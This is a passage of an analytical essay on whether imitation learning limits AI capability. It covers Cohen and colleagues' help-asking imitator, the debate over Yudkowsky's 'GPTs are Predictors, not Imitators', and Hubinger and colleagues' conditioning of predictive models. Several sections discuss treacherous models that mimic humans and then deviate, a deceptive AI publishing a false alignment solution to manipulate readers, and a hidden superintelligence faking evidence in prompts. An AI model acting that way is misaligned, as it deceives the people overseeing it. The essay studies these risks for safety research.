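The proof tracks the reciprocal of the true model's weight, which never rises on average when the demonstrator supplies the data. It behaves like a gambler's money in fair games. With w = 0.1 and α = 0.001, the reciprocal starts at 10, and the true model can drop out only if the reciprocal reaches 1,000. A gambler who starts with £10 has at most a 1% chance of ever holding £1,000, so the true model has at least a 99% chance of never dropping out.

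Cohen and colleagues also prove that the KL divergence from the imitator's course of events to the demonstrator's grows no faster than the number of steps to the power 2/3, so the average per step tends to zero. This divergence is large when the imitator causes events that the demonstrator would not. Penalties that keep a retrained model near an imitator use the same direction, while log loss minimises the divergence in the reverse direction.

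The main result, which the paper calls Preserving Unlikeliness, turns this into a limit on any particular bad event. Let p be the probability of the event if the demonstrator had acted the whole time, and t the number of steps. Define

K = t²A(24/w + 12)/α³ and x = K/(27p)

Then the probability that the event occurs under the imitator, with the true model in the top set throughout, is at most

K / [log x − 3 log log(1 + x^(1/3))]³

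This limit approaches zero as p does. The theorem also holds no matter how bad the event is, whereas earlier work assumed that losses are bounded.

With two actions, w = 0.1, α = 0.001 and 100 steps, K is 100² × 2 × 252 × 10⁹, or 5.04 × 10¹⁵. For an event that the demonstrator would cause once in a billion runs, the formula gives an upper limit of about 56 billion, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. The limit falls below 1 only if the expression in square brackets exceeds the cube root of K, about 171,452. That happens when p is below e^(−171,452), or roughly one in 10^74,461. No real risk assessment involves probabilities that small, so the theorem is a proof of principle.

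A simpler bound from partway through the proof is much tighter here. Each step of a run multiplies the probability of a course of events by at most 1 + θ, and θ can't exceed 1, so 100 steps multiply it by at most 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. With these settings, the published theorem is tighter only for runs longer than about 1.5 trillion steps. If θ stayed at or below 1% throughout, 100 steps would multiply the probability by at most about 2.7. The imitator computes θ as it runs, so operators could monitor it and halt a run in which it stayed high.

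Neither bound covers runs in which the true model drops out of the top set. With these settings, that can happen in up to 1% of runs, which is a lot for a guarantee against catastrophe. Reducing that limit to one in a million requires setting α to 10⁻⁷, which multiplies K by 10¹².

### How many questions it might take

Cohen presented the work online under the title *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. Inner alignment is the problem of making sure that a trained system doesn't pursue a goal of its own. Much of the discussion was about how many questions the imitator would have to ask.

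Christiano described a hard case with N models, one of which is true, and N decisions. At each decision, one model differs from all the others. That model is usually wrong, but at one unknown decision it is the true one, and all the others recommend the same catastrophe. The imitator can't tell that decision from the rest, so it must ask every time. The number of questions is the reciprocal of the true model's prior weight, and Christiano thought that for a real person this weight was probably below 2 to the power of minus 10¹⁴.

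Cohen agreed that the worst case is this bad but found it far-fetched. He argued that ordinary evidence would quickly eliminate most wrong models, leaving only those that predict people well at first and deviate later. How bad the problem is would then depend on how much weight these treacherous models have compared with the true one. He guessed that they have less, because a treacherous model must compute both what the human would do and when to deviate from it. Christiano replied that a program can be shorter than one of its own subroutines, for instance if it generates the subroutine from a compressed description. If a model takes a trillion bits to write down, he wouldn't be surprised if the true one needed 100 bits more than a treacherous one. There could then be 2¹⁰⁰ treacherous models with more weight than the true one.

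Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of alignment, sketched an algorithm that asks fewer questions. The number it asks depends mainly on the ratio between the combined weight of all malign models and the weight of the true one. Christiano accepted that this settled the matter for an ideal Bayesian predictor of a person whose choices involve no randomness, but he thought there was a significant chance that the ratio is 2¹⁰⁰ or more. Whether the method is practical depends on this ratio, and nobody in the exchange had a way to measure it.

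### If the true demonstrator is not on the list

Every theorem in the paper assumes realizability, meaning that one of the models is exactly the demonstrator's policy. A list of all programs would satisfy this assumption if some program reproduces the person's behaviour exactly, but no computer can run them all, and any list short enough to use will contain only approximations.

The method can then fail without warning, because the imitator asks for help only when the models in its top set differ. Suppose the club player becomes reckless when short of time, and no model on the list takes the clock into account. After enough games, all the top models may give almost the same wrong probabilities for a position with ten seconds left. The chance of the imitator asking for help there would be close to zero.

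Cohen and colleagues call the assumption infeasible in many contexts and list it as a main weakness, along with the difficulty of choosing α without knowing w. They suggest that if the best available approximation rarely causes a certain bad event, the imitator will probably rarely cause it either, but they don't prove this. For ordinary imitators trained to predict the next token, *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) gives some reason for concern. When no model on the list matches the demonstrator, the known efficient methods can multiply the unavoidable error by a factor that grows with the length of the sequence, and the paper's results suggest that doing much better is unlikely in the worst case. The paper leaves open whether access to the demonstrator would help.

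Other researchers have tried to do without a prior over models. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) judge an agent by its chance of getting through every step without a catastrophe. This standard is demanding, since a 0.01% risk per step leaves only a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 steps. They assume that when two situations are similar, the action the mentor would take in one is nearly as safe in the other as the mentor's own choice there. Even so, they prove that an algorithm must in general either keep asking its mentor for help at a steady rate or, in the worst case, almost certainly cause a catastrophe.

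They avoid this result by also requiring the mentor's policy to belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn. Both the total added risk and the rate of asking for help then tend to zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives a related result for agents whose actions change their surroundings permanently. This work replaces an unusable list of programs with assumptions about similarity, but it still requires the mentor's kind of policy to be known.

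### What the theorem limits and what it leaves open

Under its assumptions, the theorem is a formal version of the capability cap on ordinary outputs, because the "bad event" can be anything, including a feat of skill. If the demonstrator would almost never write a correct proof of a particular mathematical result, the theorem limits the imitator's chance of writing one in the same way.

The guarantee also holds in almost any environment. An unfamiliar input or a prompt designed to trick the imitator counts as another observation, so the imitator must either respond roughly as the demonstrator would or ask for help. The only restriction is that the environment and the demonstrator must respond to an action the same way whether the imitator or the demonstrator chose it. A client who writes differently to an AI than to a person would violate this condition.

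But the theorem compares only courses of events and doesn't limit how the models compute their probabilities. One of them might compute the strongest move while predicting the club player's move. Someone could take that model out of the top set and fine-tune it to win, or sample many moves from the imitator and keep only the best. Either change creates a new policy that the proof doesn't cover, so the theorem doesn't resolve the objection about latent capability.

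The proof also concerns Bayesian updating, whereas developers train neural networks by adjusting parameters. Hubinger at first objected that the proof assumed the problem away. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, pointed out that the Bayesian updating represents the training process, which could still select a model with its own goals. Hubinger accepted that the result was relevant but maintained that most of the danger comes from the ways real training differs from Bayesian updating. The algorithm's protection also depends on asking a demonstrator for help, which a base model can't do when a passage is unfamiliar because it learns from a fixed record by millions of writers.

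### When exact imitation is impossible

The proof assumes that the imitator can do whatever the demonstrator does. Christiano dropped this assumption in *Against mimicry*, an essay on Arbital, a website that explains AI alignment. He argues that machines and people have different abilities, so most real systems can't copy a person exactly in any rich domain. He still sees the appeal of a "copycat" that never does anything its user wouldn't do, because it rules out most catastrophes in an easily understood way.

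In his example, a person teaches a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds 95% of the time and takes about three seconds. In the other 5%, the pile collapses after the second block. The robot can stack the blocks too, but it needs ten seconds. It can also fail in a way that looks almost exactly like the person's failures.

By many natural measures, the robot imitates best if it fails every time, because the person fails 5% of the time but never stacks slowly. The KL divergence from robot to person is −log 0.05, or about 3.0, if the robot always fails, and infinite if it ever stacks slowly. Log loss uses the opposite order, from person to robot, and that divergence is infinite whatever the robot does, because the robot can never stack quickly. Neither order gives a better score to the slow success that the person wants. Christiano concludes that developers don't have a guarantee that the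 system will do only what they would do, and shouldn't want one.

In Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, he tried to repair the idea. An evaluator program guesses whether the human or the machine produced each attempt at a task. The machine tries to pass for the human, while the human tries to pass for the machine and must still complete the task. In the blocks example, the person would learn to stack slowly, and the robot could then copy a successful attempt. The training doesn't reward results in the outside world. But the machine can learn only what both can do in the same way. For example, if the human can only walk and the machine can only crawl, the machine never learns to move.

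Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* applies the repair to a video game in which the human sometimes collects a star and the machine can't learn to. The evaluator may learn that whoever collects a star is human. A machine trained to look human then keeps trying to collect stars and scores badly, even if it could match the human's score by other means. The human can fix this by not collecting stars. Christiano argues there that the main problem with mimicry is that copying a person is often harder than doing the task. He also expects that imitators will far exceed human ability if their demonstrators use AI assistants, which would make the approach more useful but remove the cap on capability.

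Christiano's fallback in *Against mimicry* is to have the system maximise something, even when the aim is to imitate. It could infer what the person is trying to achieve and pursue that, or it could maximise a rater's score for how well its actions reproduce the intended behaviour. A rater would presumably give slow, successful stacking a high score. Christiano called maximisation a sensible response and the only one people really understood at the time, though he still hoped to avoid some of its problems. A system that maximises a score will take whatever actions raise it, including some that no person would take, so the comparison with a demonstrator no longer limits what it does.

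## The objection that predicting people can take more ability than being one

Limiting what an imitator does doesn't limit what it works out in the process, which is the subject of Yudkowsky's objection. He published *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* in April 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, to answer people who reasoned that a model trained on human text has no use for abilities humans lack and so won't learn any. BabyBeluga, a commenter who defended the essay, had heard skilled Google engineers argue that even enormous networks must stop at human level because the internet is at human level.

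Yudkowsky asks the reader to imagine sitting in a box and predicting the next word of every text on the internet. He thinks this task can require more intelligence than the smartest of the writers had, and gives examples of text that was easy to write but is hard to predict.

### What the writer has and the predictor must infer

Yudkowsky uses factoring to show that a predictor may need more intelligence than the writer did. Somewhere online there is probably a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers and then the two primes. Whoever made the list picked the primes and multiplied them, which for 89 and 97 takes a minute on paper. Someone who sees only 8,633 and has to predict the next number must find a factor, and if she tries the primes in order she succeeds on the 24th. The other factor then takes a single division. With primes hundreds of digits long, a computer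 can still multiply them instantly, but there is no publicly known way to recover them from the product in a practical amount of time. Yudkowsky doesn't expect any GPT to do this, and his argument doesn't require it.

His second example uses a hash function, which scrambles a text into a short string of characters called a hash. Computing the hash from the text is easy, but nobody has a practical way to recover the text from the hash. A web page that lists hashes first and the original texts second is easy to write, but predicting the texts from the hashes requires reversing the function.

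Ordinary writing can also be harder to predict than to produce. A scientist writing a results section reports what the instruments showed, but a predictor has to anticipate the finding from the description of the method. A journalist reports events that perhaps nobody could have foreseen. Yudkowsky credits the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever with the general point that learning to predict text means learning to predict the causal processes "of which the text is a shadow."

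*The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, an essay from mid-2026, gives a medical version of this objection, which it credits to Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares. Doctors write case histories of patients with a new disease that none of them understands. In one, a doctor records that a bat farmer came in with a cough and later developed a fever. A weak predictor predicts "fever" because the word often appears near "cough". To keep improving, a predictor needs something like a theory of the disease, which the doctors never had.

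In all these cases the writer has something that the reader lacks, such as the primes, the original text or the patient in the next room. If we call it z, the writer only has to put z into words. The predictor has to compute

p(next words | text so far) = Σ p(z | text so far) × p(next words | z)

with the sum running over everything z might be. The second factor is the writer's job. The first is an inference that the writer never had to make.

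Predicting text takes more ability than writing it only where the text contains clues that a better reasoner could use. A commenter under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* compared simulating a coin flip with predicting one. A simulation only has to come up heads half the time, which is much easier than calling an actual flip. But if nothing in the text bears on the flip, even the best possible predictor assigns heads a 50% chance, so extra intelligence doesn't help.

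Blake, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubts that text can reveal the thoughts behind it. People make mistakes and only partly understand most situations, and language is imprecise, so text may not hold enough information. This doubt is reasonable for a single passage. But it concerns a limit on how much anyone could infer, and there is no reason for that limit to match how much people can infer. For example, a thousand case histories might together show how a disease progresses even if no doctor had read more than ten of them.

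Yudkowsky's remaining point is that people spend hours or days on much of what they publish, while a network computes each token's probabilities in a fixed number of steps, which he guessed was about 200 for GPT-4. His example was a rap battle that takes a person an hour to write, and the alignment researcher Jan Kulveit replied that people also rap on the spot. Another commenter offered a better example, computer code. Even in 2023, language models often got code right in one pass where programmers needed several drafts. The predictor gets some help from the earlier part of a polished text, which already contains some of the author's thinking. Even so, training rewards a network for reaching the author's results faster than the author did, and that speed needn't involve any idea the author lacked.

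### Knowing which mistake comes next

Human text is full of mistakes. Yudkowsky argues that these make an imitator more capable rather than less, because training rewards a model for predicting them, and someone who can tell which error you are about to make knows more than you do at that moment. An actress with this ability could play you and make your mistakes at the right moments without being as error-prone as you are.

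Yudkowsky gives the example of somebody asking you to make up random words, and you say "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo." You need no skill for this, since whatever you say is by definition something a human said. A mind that hears the first three words, and has perhaps read everything you ever posted, might give "mongo" a probability of 20%. Its log loss on that word would be 1.6, compared with 9.2 for a predictor that gives equal probability to each of 10,000 made-up words. Yudkowsky stresses that GPTs are not at this level, but he argues that such a mind could imitate you convincingly and still be far more intelligent than you.

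Yudkowsky thinks working out exactly who is talking would be the harder part of predicting people, which counts against the reply that a predictor just has a general talent for being people plus a small routine that picks the right person. He adds that someone who predicts how a flint handaxe will chip doesn't do it by behaving like flint. In the comments under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Paul Christiano also doubted that GPT first picks out a person and then simulates them, though he thought much of its ability might still come from copying human thought processes.

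A system can also be better at predicting something than at producing it. Yudkowsky contrasted GPTs with generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces examples and a second tries to tell them from real ones. The first network could make flawless hash-and-text pairs by choosing a sentence, computing its hash and printing the hash first. A commenter worked out that next-token training would instead produce pairs that don't match. The characters of a hash look random, so the best feasible prediction gives each possible character an equal chance. When it reaches the sentence, a network that can't break the hash predicts the sorts of sentences people usually write. A sample is then a meaningless string followed by an unrelated sentence, and anyone with a hashing program can detect the mismatch. The network is worse at producing these pairs than the person who made the list, although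 its training task is harder.

Another commenter objected that even a tiny rise in the probability of the right sentence would lower the loss a little. The first commenter replied that in practice training would never pick up a gain that small. Christiano questioned the contrast, because he thought continuing a text so well that a judge can't tell the result from human writing is even harder than predicting the text.

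### A pupil who drops the carry

A small calculation shows how an imitator can hold more ability than it displays. Suppose a pupil does sums that all involve a carry and have answers between 0 and 999. She gets 70% right. In 20% she forgets the carry, so that 347 + 238 comes out as 575 instead of 585. In the other 10% she writes any of the remaining 998 numbers at random. The best predictor of her answers gives 0.7 to the correct sum, 0.2 to the sum without the carry, and divides 0.1 among the rest. Its average log loss, in nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms), is

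−0.7 log 0.7 − 0.2 log 0.2 − 0.1 log(0.1/998) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.92 = 1.49

Predictors that know less do worse:

| What the predictor can do | Average log loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| Guesses evenly among 1,000 answers | 6.91 |
| Can add, and expects the pupil to be right 99% of the time | 3.46 |
| Can add, and knows how often she is wrong but not how | 2.68 |
| Can add, and knows about the dropped carry | 1.49 |

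Most of the improvement comes from being able to add. To put 70% on 585 for a sum that wasn't in its training data, the predictor needs a way to work out 585. It also needs to work out 575, because it has to give probabilities for both answers at once. Running the pupil's own method once would produce only one of them.

Samples from this predictor are right 70% of the time, just as the pupil is. Its most probable answer is right for every sum, and taking the most common answer from many samples would work about as well. So training on log loss can produce an imitator that contains a perfect adder, even though its ordinary outputs are exactly at the pupil's level.

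The example doesn't show ability above the best human. The pupil's teacher can add, and after marking enough homework she would make the same predictions. The predictor needed only primary-school arithmetic and some attention to one child's habits.

Suppose the "random" errors in the example aren't random, because the pupil misreads digits in a way that leaves only ten possible wrong answers, all equally likely. A predictor that discovered this would cut its loss further, from 1.49 to 1.03. The pupil certainly hasn't noticed the pattern, and the teacher may not have either, but the loss depends only on the pupil's answers, not on what anybody knows about them. The predictor can improve this way only if there is a pattern to find. Kulveit similarly distinguishes systematic errors, which are often easiest to predict by re-running the process that produced them, from truly random ones, which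 are no more predictable than lottery numbers.

### Whether the two tasks can be compared

Yudkowsky ended his essay with a stronger claim, calling it "naked mathematical truth" that the task GPTs are trained on is harder than being an actual human. Since the task is different and harder, he wrote, it would be surprising if GPTs ended up thinking the way humans do.

Kulveit accepted that learning to predict the internet need not stop at human level, but he rejected this argument for it. Human brains also spend much of their effort predicting what the senses will report next. With no limit on resources, that task is as open-ended as predicting text. A friend of Kulveit's had analysed collision data for the detection of the Higgs boson, which required a human brain to model the combined output of a vast number of particle collisions. If an unlimited task implied unlimited ability, people would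 have unlimited ability too. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* draws on the same theory, predictive coding, in which the brain adjusts its connections towards whatever would have best predicted the latest sensation.

Yudkowsky replied that he had compared GPT's task with being an actual human, not with every task one could describe a brain as attempting. He meant that being an actual human isn't enough to solve GPT's task. Kulveit called this a type error, a comparison between things of different kinds. A task has no level of difficulty until someone says how well it must be done. Predicting the signals in a human retina well enough to get through the day is easier than predicting the internet almost perfectly, but we learn little from that because the two standards differ. If we set realistic standards for both, neither task ranks as harder. In 2023, GPT-4 could predict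 text better than a person but couldn't do what a person does with their eyes. Failing at one task also doesn't put a mind below whatever succeeds at it. For example, Kulveit can't store a random number of 50,000 digits, but his phone can.

Kulveit did think GPT-4 was superhuman in breadth, because it modelled the writing of all humanity. One person would do badly at that, just as one person would do badly at recommending products to a hundred million Amazon customers. But a person who studied a single customer would probably make better recommendations for that customer than Amazon's software. Similarly, Kulveit guessed that if every human studied one other human in depth, humanity as a whole would have predicted text significantly better than GPT-4 did.

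Yudkowsky narrowed his disagreement with Kulveit in his second reply in the discussion of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. He said the essay answered the argument that imitating human text can't make a system smarter than the people who wrote it. He agreed it would be false to say that the AI's task is harder in principle than the tasks humans evolved to solve, and said he hadn't meant that. Kulveit agreed that the argument Yudkowsky was answering is wrong, and maintained only that parts of the essay don't justify its conclusion.

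Kulveit has the stronger argument about the wording. "Harder than being a human" implies a comparison that can't be made, and the inference about how GPTs think doesn't depend on it. A later reviewer pointed out that if the question is whether GPTs think differently from us, surely it matters whether their training task is different, not whether it is harder.

### Why an incentive is not yet an ability

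The more serious criticism is that we can infer very little about the loss a real network reaches from the lowest possible loss. Kulveit noted that people have an incentive to predict winning lottery numbers, and some try, but we learn nothing about their intelligence from the difficulty of the task. A commenter under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* offered a million dollars to anyone who could prove in the next five minutes that P ≠ NP, a famous open problem in computer science, and asked whether the offer had made anyone smarter.

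Christiano's example is a game of rock-paper-scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, so in one sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's Last Theorem. But if training produces a player that wins 33% of its games, the difficulty of perfect play is irrelevant, because choosing at random does equally well. He applied the same reasoning to GPT-4, which was nowhere near the lowest possible loss. He thought reaching GPT-4's loss on its task was probably much easier than reaching a human's level on the human task.

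The encrypted game also suggests which of Yudkowsky's examples should worry a developer. Someone who gets a little better at code-breaking, but not good enough to read the move, wins no more games than before, so training has nothing to reinforce and the skill never develops. The same is true of hashes and products of very large primes. They prove that the task of prediction has no ceiling at human level, but they don't give a network a way to exceed that level. With the new disease, by contrast, each small improvement in understanding how the illness progresses gives slightly better predictions of fevers, which training can reinforce. Evidence that a network could pass human level has to come from examples of this second kind.

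Even there, the reward may be small. A commenter, Ward A, noticed that the loss counts every word equally. In "It was a rainy day in Nairobi, the capital of", people care whether the model knows the country, but "rainy" and "capital" count just as much. Ward A concluded that tests built around what people care about underrate these models. Equal weighting also means that training may put little pressure on the abilities people care about. If one token in a million depends on foreseeing a scientific result, and perfect foresight would reduce the loss on that token by 5 nats, the average loss falls by only 0.000005 nats. A network of limited size will improve elsewhere first. Kulveit calls this cognitive economy, and he doubts that a bounded system would use much of its capacity to predict strings of made-up words. General skills such as arithmetic or reasoning about causes are more likely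 to be learned, because they lower the loss a little in a great many places.

Another sceptic in the thread considered discussion of near-perfect prediction irrelevant, because these systems have finite size and data, and growth that looks exponential usually levels off. They wrote that Yudkowsky had to make it plausible that real networks would get that good. The commenter also remarked that text which manipulated people and took over the world would be a prediction error, since none of the sources would write it. Cohen and Hutter later made a similar point. A defender answered that Yudkowsky was rebutting people who said such systems could never surpass humans, not predicting near-perfect GPTs, and that a system doesn't have to break hashes to be dangerous.

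This defence is correct, but it reduces the objection from a prediction about future models to a denial that one particular barrier exists. Whether future models pass human level then depends on resources, as several people on both sides recognised. One defender observed that many people are trying to improve GPTs at prediction as fast as possible, while nobody is doing that to an individual human brain. The commenter who had offered the million dollars agreed about where the danger was, writing that human brains don't multiply in size every few months.

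### Thinking in order to predict, or by predicting

Christiano thought the loss function doesn't settle how a network would acquire impressive abilities. The model might do its most useful thinking in order to predict what a human would say, or the useful thinking might happen because it is predicting a human who is thinking. He suggested asking the model directly for the outcome of a news story, then having it predict a person reasoning step by step about what will happen next. If the second method gives better forecasts, an important part of the model's ability consists of human reasoning steps that it has learned to copy, and that work for it for the same reason they work for us.

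In 2023 he thought the direct forecast benefited from unspoken knowledge of how news stories go, which people lack, but that copied reasoning was more useful for most economically valuable tasks. In the limit of very good prediction, he expected the model to be intelligent in its own right and to gain almost nothing from following human steps. But he also expected AI to transform the world well before that limit, so which method works better would remain an empirical question. Kulveit likewise expected a mixture. The balance between the two affects whether imitation caps capability, because copied reasoning steps are limited, at least individually, by the people who devised them, while direct prediction has no such limit.

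dxu and habryka, in *Goal oriented cognition in “a single forward pass”*, discuss a related question. People learn from feedback to avoid lines of thought that go nowhere, whereas a language model may fall into the same trap every time. dxu asks whether this implies that a model would have to reach human-level intelligence internally before its output could successfully mirror human output. habryka strongly predicts that it would develop many "vastly superhuman capabilities", and names memorised facts, next-token prediction and speed at writing code. Those examples are all of breadth, speed or prediction itself. They put a model above every individual author without implying that it could solve a problem no human could.

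A commenter called titotal asked how well a GPT trained only on human chess games would play. Its best strategy would be to model how a player like Magnus Carlsen thinks in a given position. That would take a brilliant understanding of how humans play chess, but titotal still expected the chess program Stockfish to beat it easily. Tom Shlomi replied that this would be right if text always put causes before effects, but many texts give the outcome first. If game records name the winner before listing the moves, a user can write "White wins" at the top and ask for the moves that follow. Shlomi thought a good enough predictor would then play at a superhuman level.

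The club player from earlier, who captures 70% of the time and retreats 30%, shows how much of this is right. Suppose he goes on to win 40% of the games in which he captures and 60% of those in which he retreats, or 46% of them all. Among the games he won, the share with the retreat is

0.3 × 0.6 / 0.46 = 39%

To get from 30% to 39%, the predictor must know that the retreat is the better move, and by how much, even if the player doesn't. Using the header well therefore takes a better understanding of chess than the player has. But the header can't multiply the probability of any move in this position by more than 1/0.46, or about 2.2. A brilliant move that he finds once in a million games would still appear only about twice in a million. These adjustments add up over a whole game, so the predictor's play should improve, but nothing in the exchange shows that it would surpass the best humans.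 titotal conceded that a future GPT might beat the best human this way, but still saw it as pattern-matching on human games, a handicap Stockfish doesn't have.

### The claim that survives

The argument resumed during the annual review of 2023 posts on LessWrong, the forum that hosts the essay. The review ended in February 2025. One reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* accused Yudkowsky of advancing bold claims and defending only modest ones. According to the reviewer, Yudkowsky claimed in the title that GPTs are predictors and not imitators, but argued only that they are trained on a prediction task. He also claimed that GPT's task is harder than being a human, but in the comments he defended only the claim that being a human isn't enough to solve it. The reviewer agreed with both modest claims. A harsher reviewer wrote that readers had accepted an invalid argument because its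 author was famous and its conclusion was correct.

A defender replied that the critics had focused on the minimum of the loss, which no real system will reach, whereas the essay is about its slope at the point where a system is roughly as capable as a human. There, getting better at inference still lowers the loss, so training still pushes in that direction. Another participant said more simply that the task is harder than doing it as well as a human does. Yudkowsky confirmed that this was what he had meant. Kulveit answered that he had never disputed the broad claim, only the specific step about comparing tasks.

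This reading is sound, and it requires neither a perfect predictor nor a comparison between GPTs and brains. Its limitation, which the same participant acknowledged, is that almost every task has this property, including playing chess and calculating the digits of pi. An AI trained on any of them need not stop at human level. So nothing special about text makes a predictor exceed people, but human level isn't the barrier many had assumed.

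*The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2026) makes only this version of the claim. It concludes that there is "no clear ceiling" on how smart language models could get, but says explicitly that this doesn't make them smarter than humans. As a sign of progress, it cites a question about how many faces each half of a cube has after the cube is cut in half. An old Facebook model answered three, which sounds right because three is half of six, whereas current models correctly answer six. The example illustrates the difference between associating words and working something out, but it is weak evidence about imitation because developers now also train models in ways other than imitation.

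The surviving claim refutes the simplest argument for a cap, that a system trained on human text can't learn what humans don't know. It doesn't refute Cohen and Hutter's case, which doesn't depend on such a cap. But a developer who wants imitation to limit a system's abilities can't rely on the loss function for that limit. It would have to come from the size of the network, the information in the data, or a decision to stop using or improving the predictor at some point.

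## Using a predictor only up to the level of the best humans

In 2023, Hubinger and colleagues proposed that developers have a predictor predict only what humans would write, never what an AI would write. They accept that a capable language model may contain more knowledge than any author it learned from. Developers would still get useful work from it within this limit. The main example of such work is research on AI safety.

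Proponents of this approach expect more from it than from imitation, because a predictor could write the papers of people who never existed, such as a research group with five years free of interruptions and money worries. The imagined group would still be human, so its papers should contain nothing humans couldn't have written.

### Cameras and hidden causes

Hubinger and colleagues use the word "camera" for the process that turns a small part of the world, with its authors, laboratories and wars, into training data. A language model's camera consists of people writing, websites publishing what they write, and programs copying and filtering the pages. The proposal depends on the idea that, although the model learns only from what this camera records, it has to infer what is happening out of view to predict the next record well.

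On this view, a prompt is evidence about parts of the world it doesn't describe, and the model can use it to infer earlier events. If tomorrow's newspaper reports that somebody has dug up treasure in Toronto, the treasure was almost certainly there yesterday. The inference also depends on what other information the model has. Given a report that Hubinger has left the San Francisco Bay Area, a model with little other information might infer that he went home to his family, but a model with the information that he grew up in the Bay Area would have to infer another reason, such as an earthquake.

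Hubinger and colleagues doubt that large models simulate one author at a time, because what people write depends on what is happening around them. They expect a model to represent an author's immediate surroundings in detail and distant events more roughly, since distant events have less effect on the next word.

Users can specify only observations, not the facts behind them. A predictor trained on footage from a vault's security camera predicts the same picture whether a diamond is still inside or a thief has taken it and put a screen showing it in front of the camera. Similarly, stating in a prompt that experts have endorsed a proof doesn't make the proof correct.

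### Choosing an author

Hubinger and colleagues had GPT-3.5 continue from the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem". The model wrote that no single solution exists, as a real paper with that title probably would. They then added to the title that this was a technical report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). This changed the likely author but not the model's abilities, and the model began a report that claimed to present a full solution.

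They couldn't tell whether the second text was the model's best attempt or just a prediction of what a more confident author would write. OpenAI had also fine-tuned this model, and the same change of title didn't seem to work on a base model.

A prompt can specify the setting too. If every training document carried its date and web address, developers could ask for a page from a reliable site on a chosen day. They could also have the model predict a single researcher who is well rested and in a good mood. Hubinger and colleagues think a long run of one person's best days could be very useful, even though no single day exceeds what that person can do.

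### How much to ask for

They expect ordinary prompts to become unsafe when used to get better work than a median human would produce. With careful prompts, they hope to reach a level they call "max human", the most that any group of highly capable people could accomplish under perfect conditions in a reasonable time, such as five years. They know of no safe way to prompt for work beyond that level, because no conceivable group of humans could have written it.

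The model's own ability sets another limit. *Conditioning Predictive Models* advises developers to ask for work exactly at the capability elicitation frontier, which is the most that a model can do at its current stage of development. Asking for more doesn't improve the work, because the model can't produce anything better, and it makes a human author less plausible. The paper therefore advises against requesting a full solution to the alignment problem until a model can produce one.

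To find the frontier, developers could prompt the model with descriptions of increasingly impressive and unlikely work, and stop when the results no longer improve. This would be simple for a chess imitator, because they could raise the player ratings at the top of the game record until the model's play leveled off. Research has no comparable scale, and near the max-human level few people could judge which of two papers was better. Developers would also have to go at least one step past the frontier to learn where it was.

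The plan assumes that the first models able to transform society will be useful enough, while still below the max-human level, to help people align their successors. Hubinger and colleagues say the plan doesn't extend to arbitrarily capable models.

### When the likeliest author is an AI

In 1990, an exceptionally strong chess game almost certainly came from exceptional humans, but by 2022 a strong enough game almost certainly came from a computer. A good predictor given the record of such a game will therefore predict the next move a chess program would make. In any field where AI systems come to outdo people, a good predictor asked for extraordinary work will likewise predict what an AI would produce.

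Bayes' rule shows how quickly this can happen:

odds that an AI wrote it = (AI authors / human authors) × (chance that an AI's paper is this good / chance that a human's paper is this good)

In this illustration, with invented numbers, AIs write 1% of the papers on some subject.

| Paper requested | Chance for a human author | Chance for an AI author | Probability that the author is an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
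| Competent | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 1% |
| Best of the year | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 9% |
| Best of the decade | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| Beyond any so far | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 | 91% |

AIs rarely write the best paper of the decade either, but in this example they do so a hundred times as often as people. About half the samples for that request would continue as an AI would. Those samples would no longer be limited by human ability, only by how well the predictor could work out what such an AI would write.

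Hubinger and colleagues worry more about the predicted AI's motives. The most likely source of a sudden solution to alignment might be a deceptive AI that published it to manipulate readers. A good predictor would give some probability to such an AI existing even if the training data contained none. The danger also doesn't require a superintelligent predictor, since it would be unwise to trust even a human researcher's work if the researcher were trying hard to write exactly what a malign superintelligence would write.

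Prompts that tell a model to think step by step carry the same risk, because they work partly by making it likely that a good reasoner wrote the text. Once AIs reason better than people, that reasoner is likely to be an AI.

The evidence from 2023 is thin. GPT-3.5 ended one article about the future of AI with "This article was written by an AI writer." When the researchers put the byline at the start, the model filled in the name Sophia. The model may have picked up signs of machine writing in its own article. But bylines at the end may be more common for AI authors, and fine-tuning may have taught the model to call itself an AI.

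The mechanism also makes the proposal partly circular. Predicting the future is fairly safe if misaligned AIs are unlikely to exist in it, but dangerous otherwise. Unless developers can make such AIs less likely, the method works only when things would have gone well anyway.

### Making a human author more plausible

One remedy is to write a prompt that describes a world where nobody could have built a powerful AI. For example, a disaster might have destroyed the chip factories, or a nuclear war might have set civilisation back but left some safety researchers alive to work for decades. These events only have to be plausible to the predictor, and people in the real world could use the research it predicts.

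This works only up to a point, because a superintelligence might already exist in secret and fake the evidence in a prompt. Suppose the predictor assigns a probability of 1 in 10,000 to such an AI existing, and assume that the AI could produce any text a prompt might contain. If the prompt describes something that would otherwise happen one time in 100, there is about a 1% chance that the AI is behind it. If the prompt describes a one-in-a-million event, the chance is about 99%. These calculations depend on the predictor's probabilities, which developers might not know. A model with a better understanding of international politics might assign nuclear war a far lower probability than they would. Assuming that the AI could produce any prompt exaggerates the danger, though, because a real AI wouldn't know exactly which prompts people will use.

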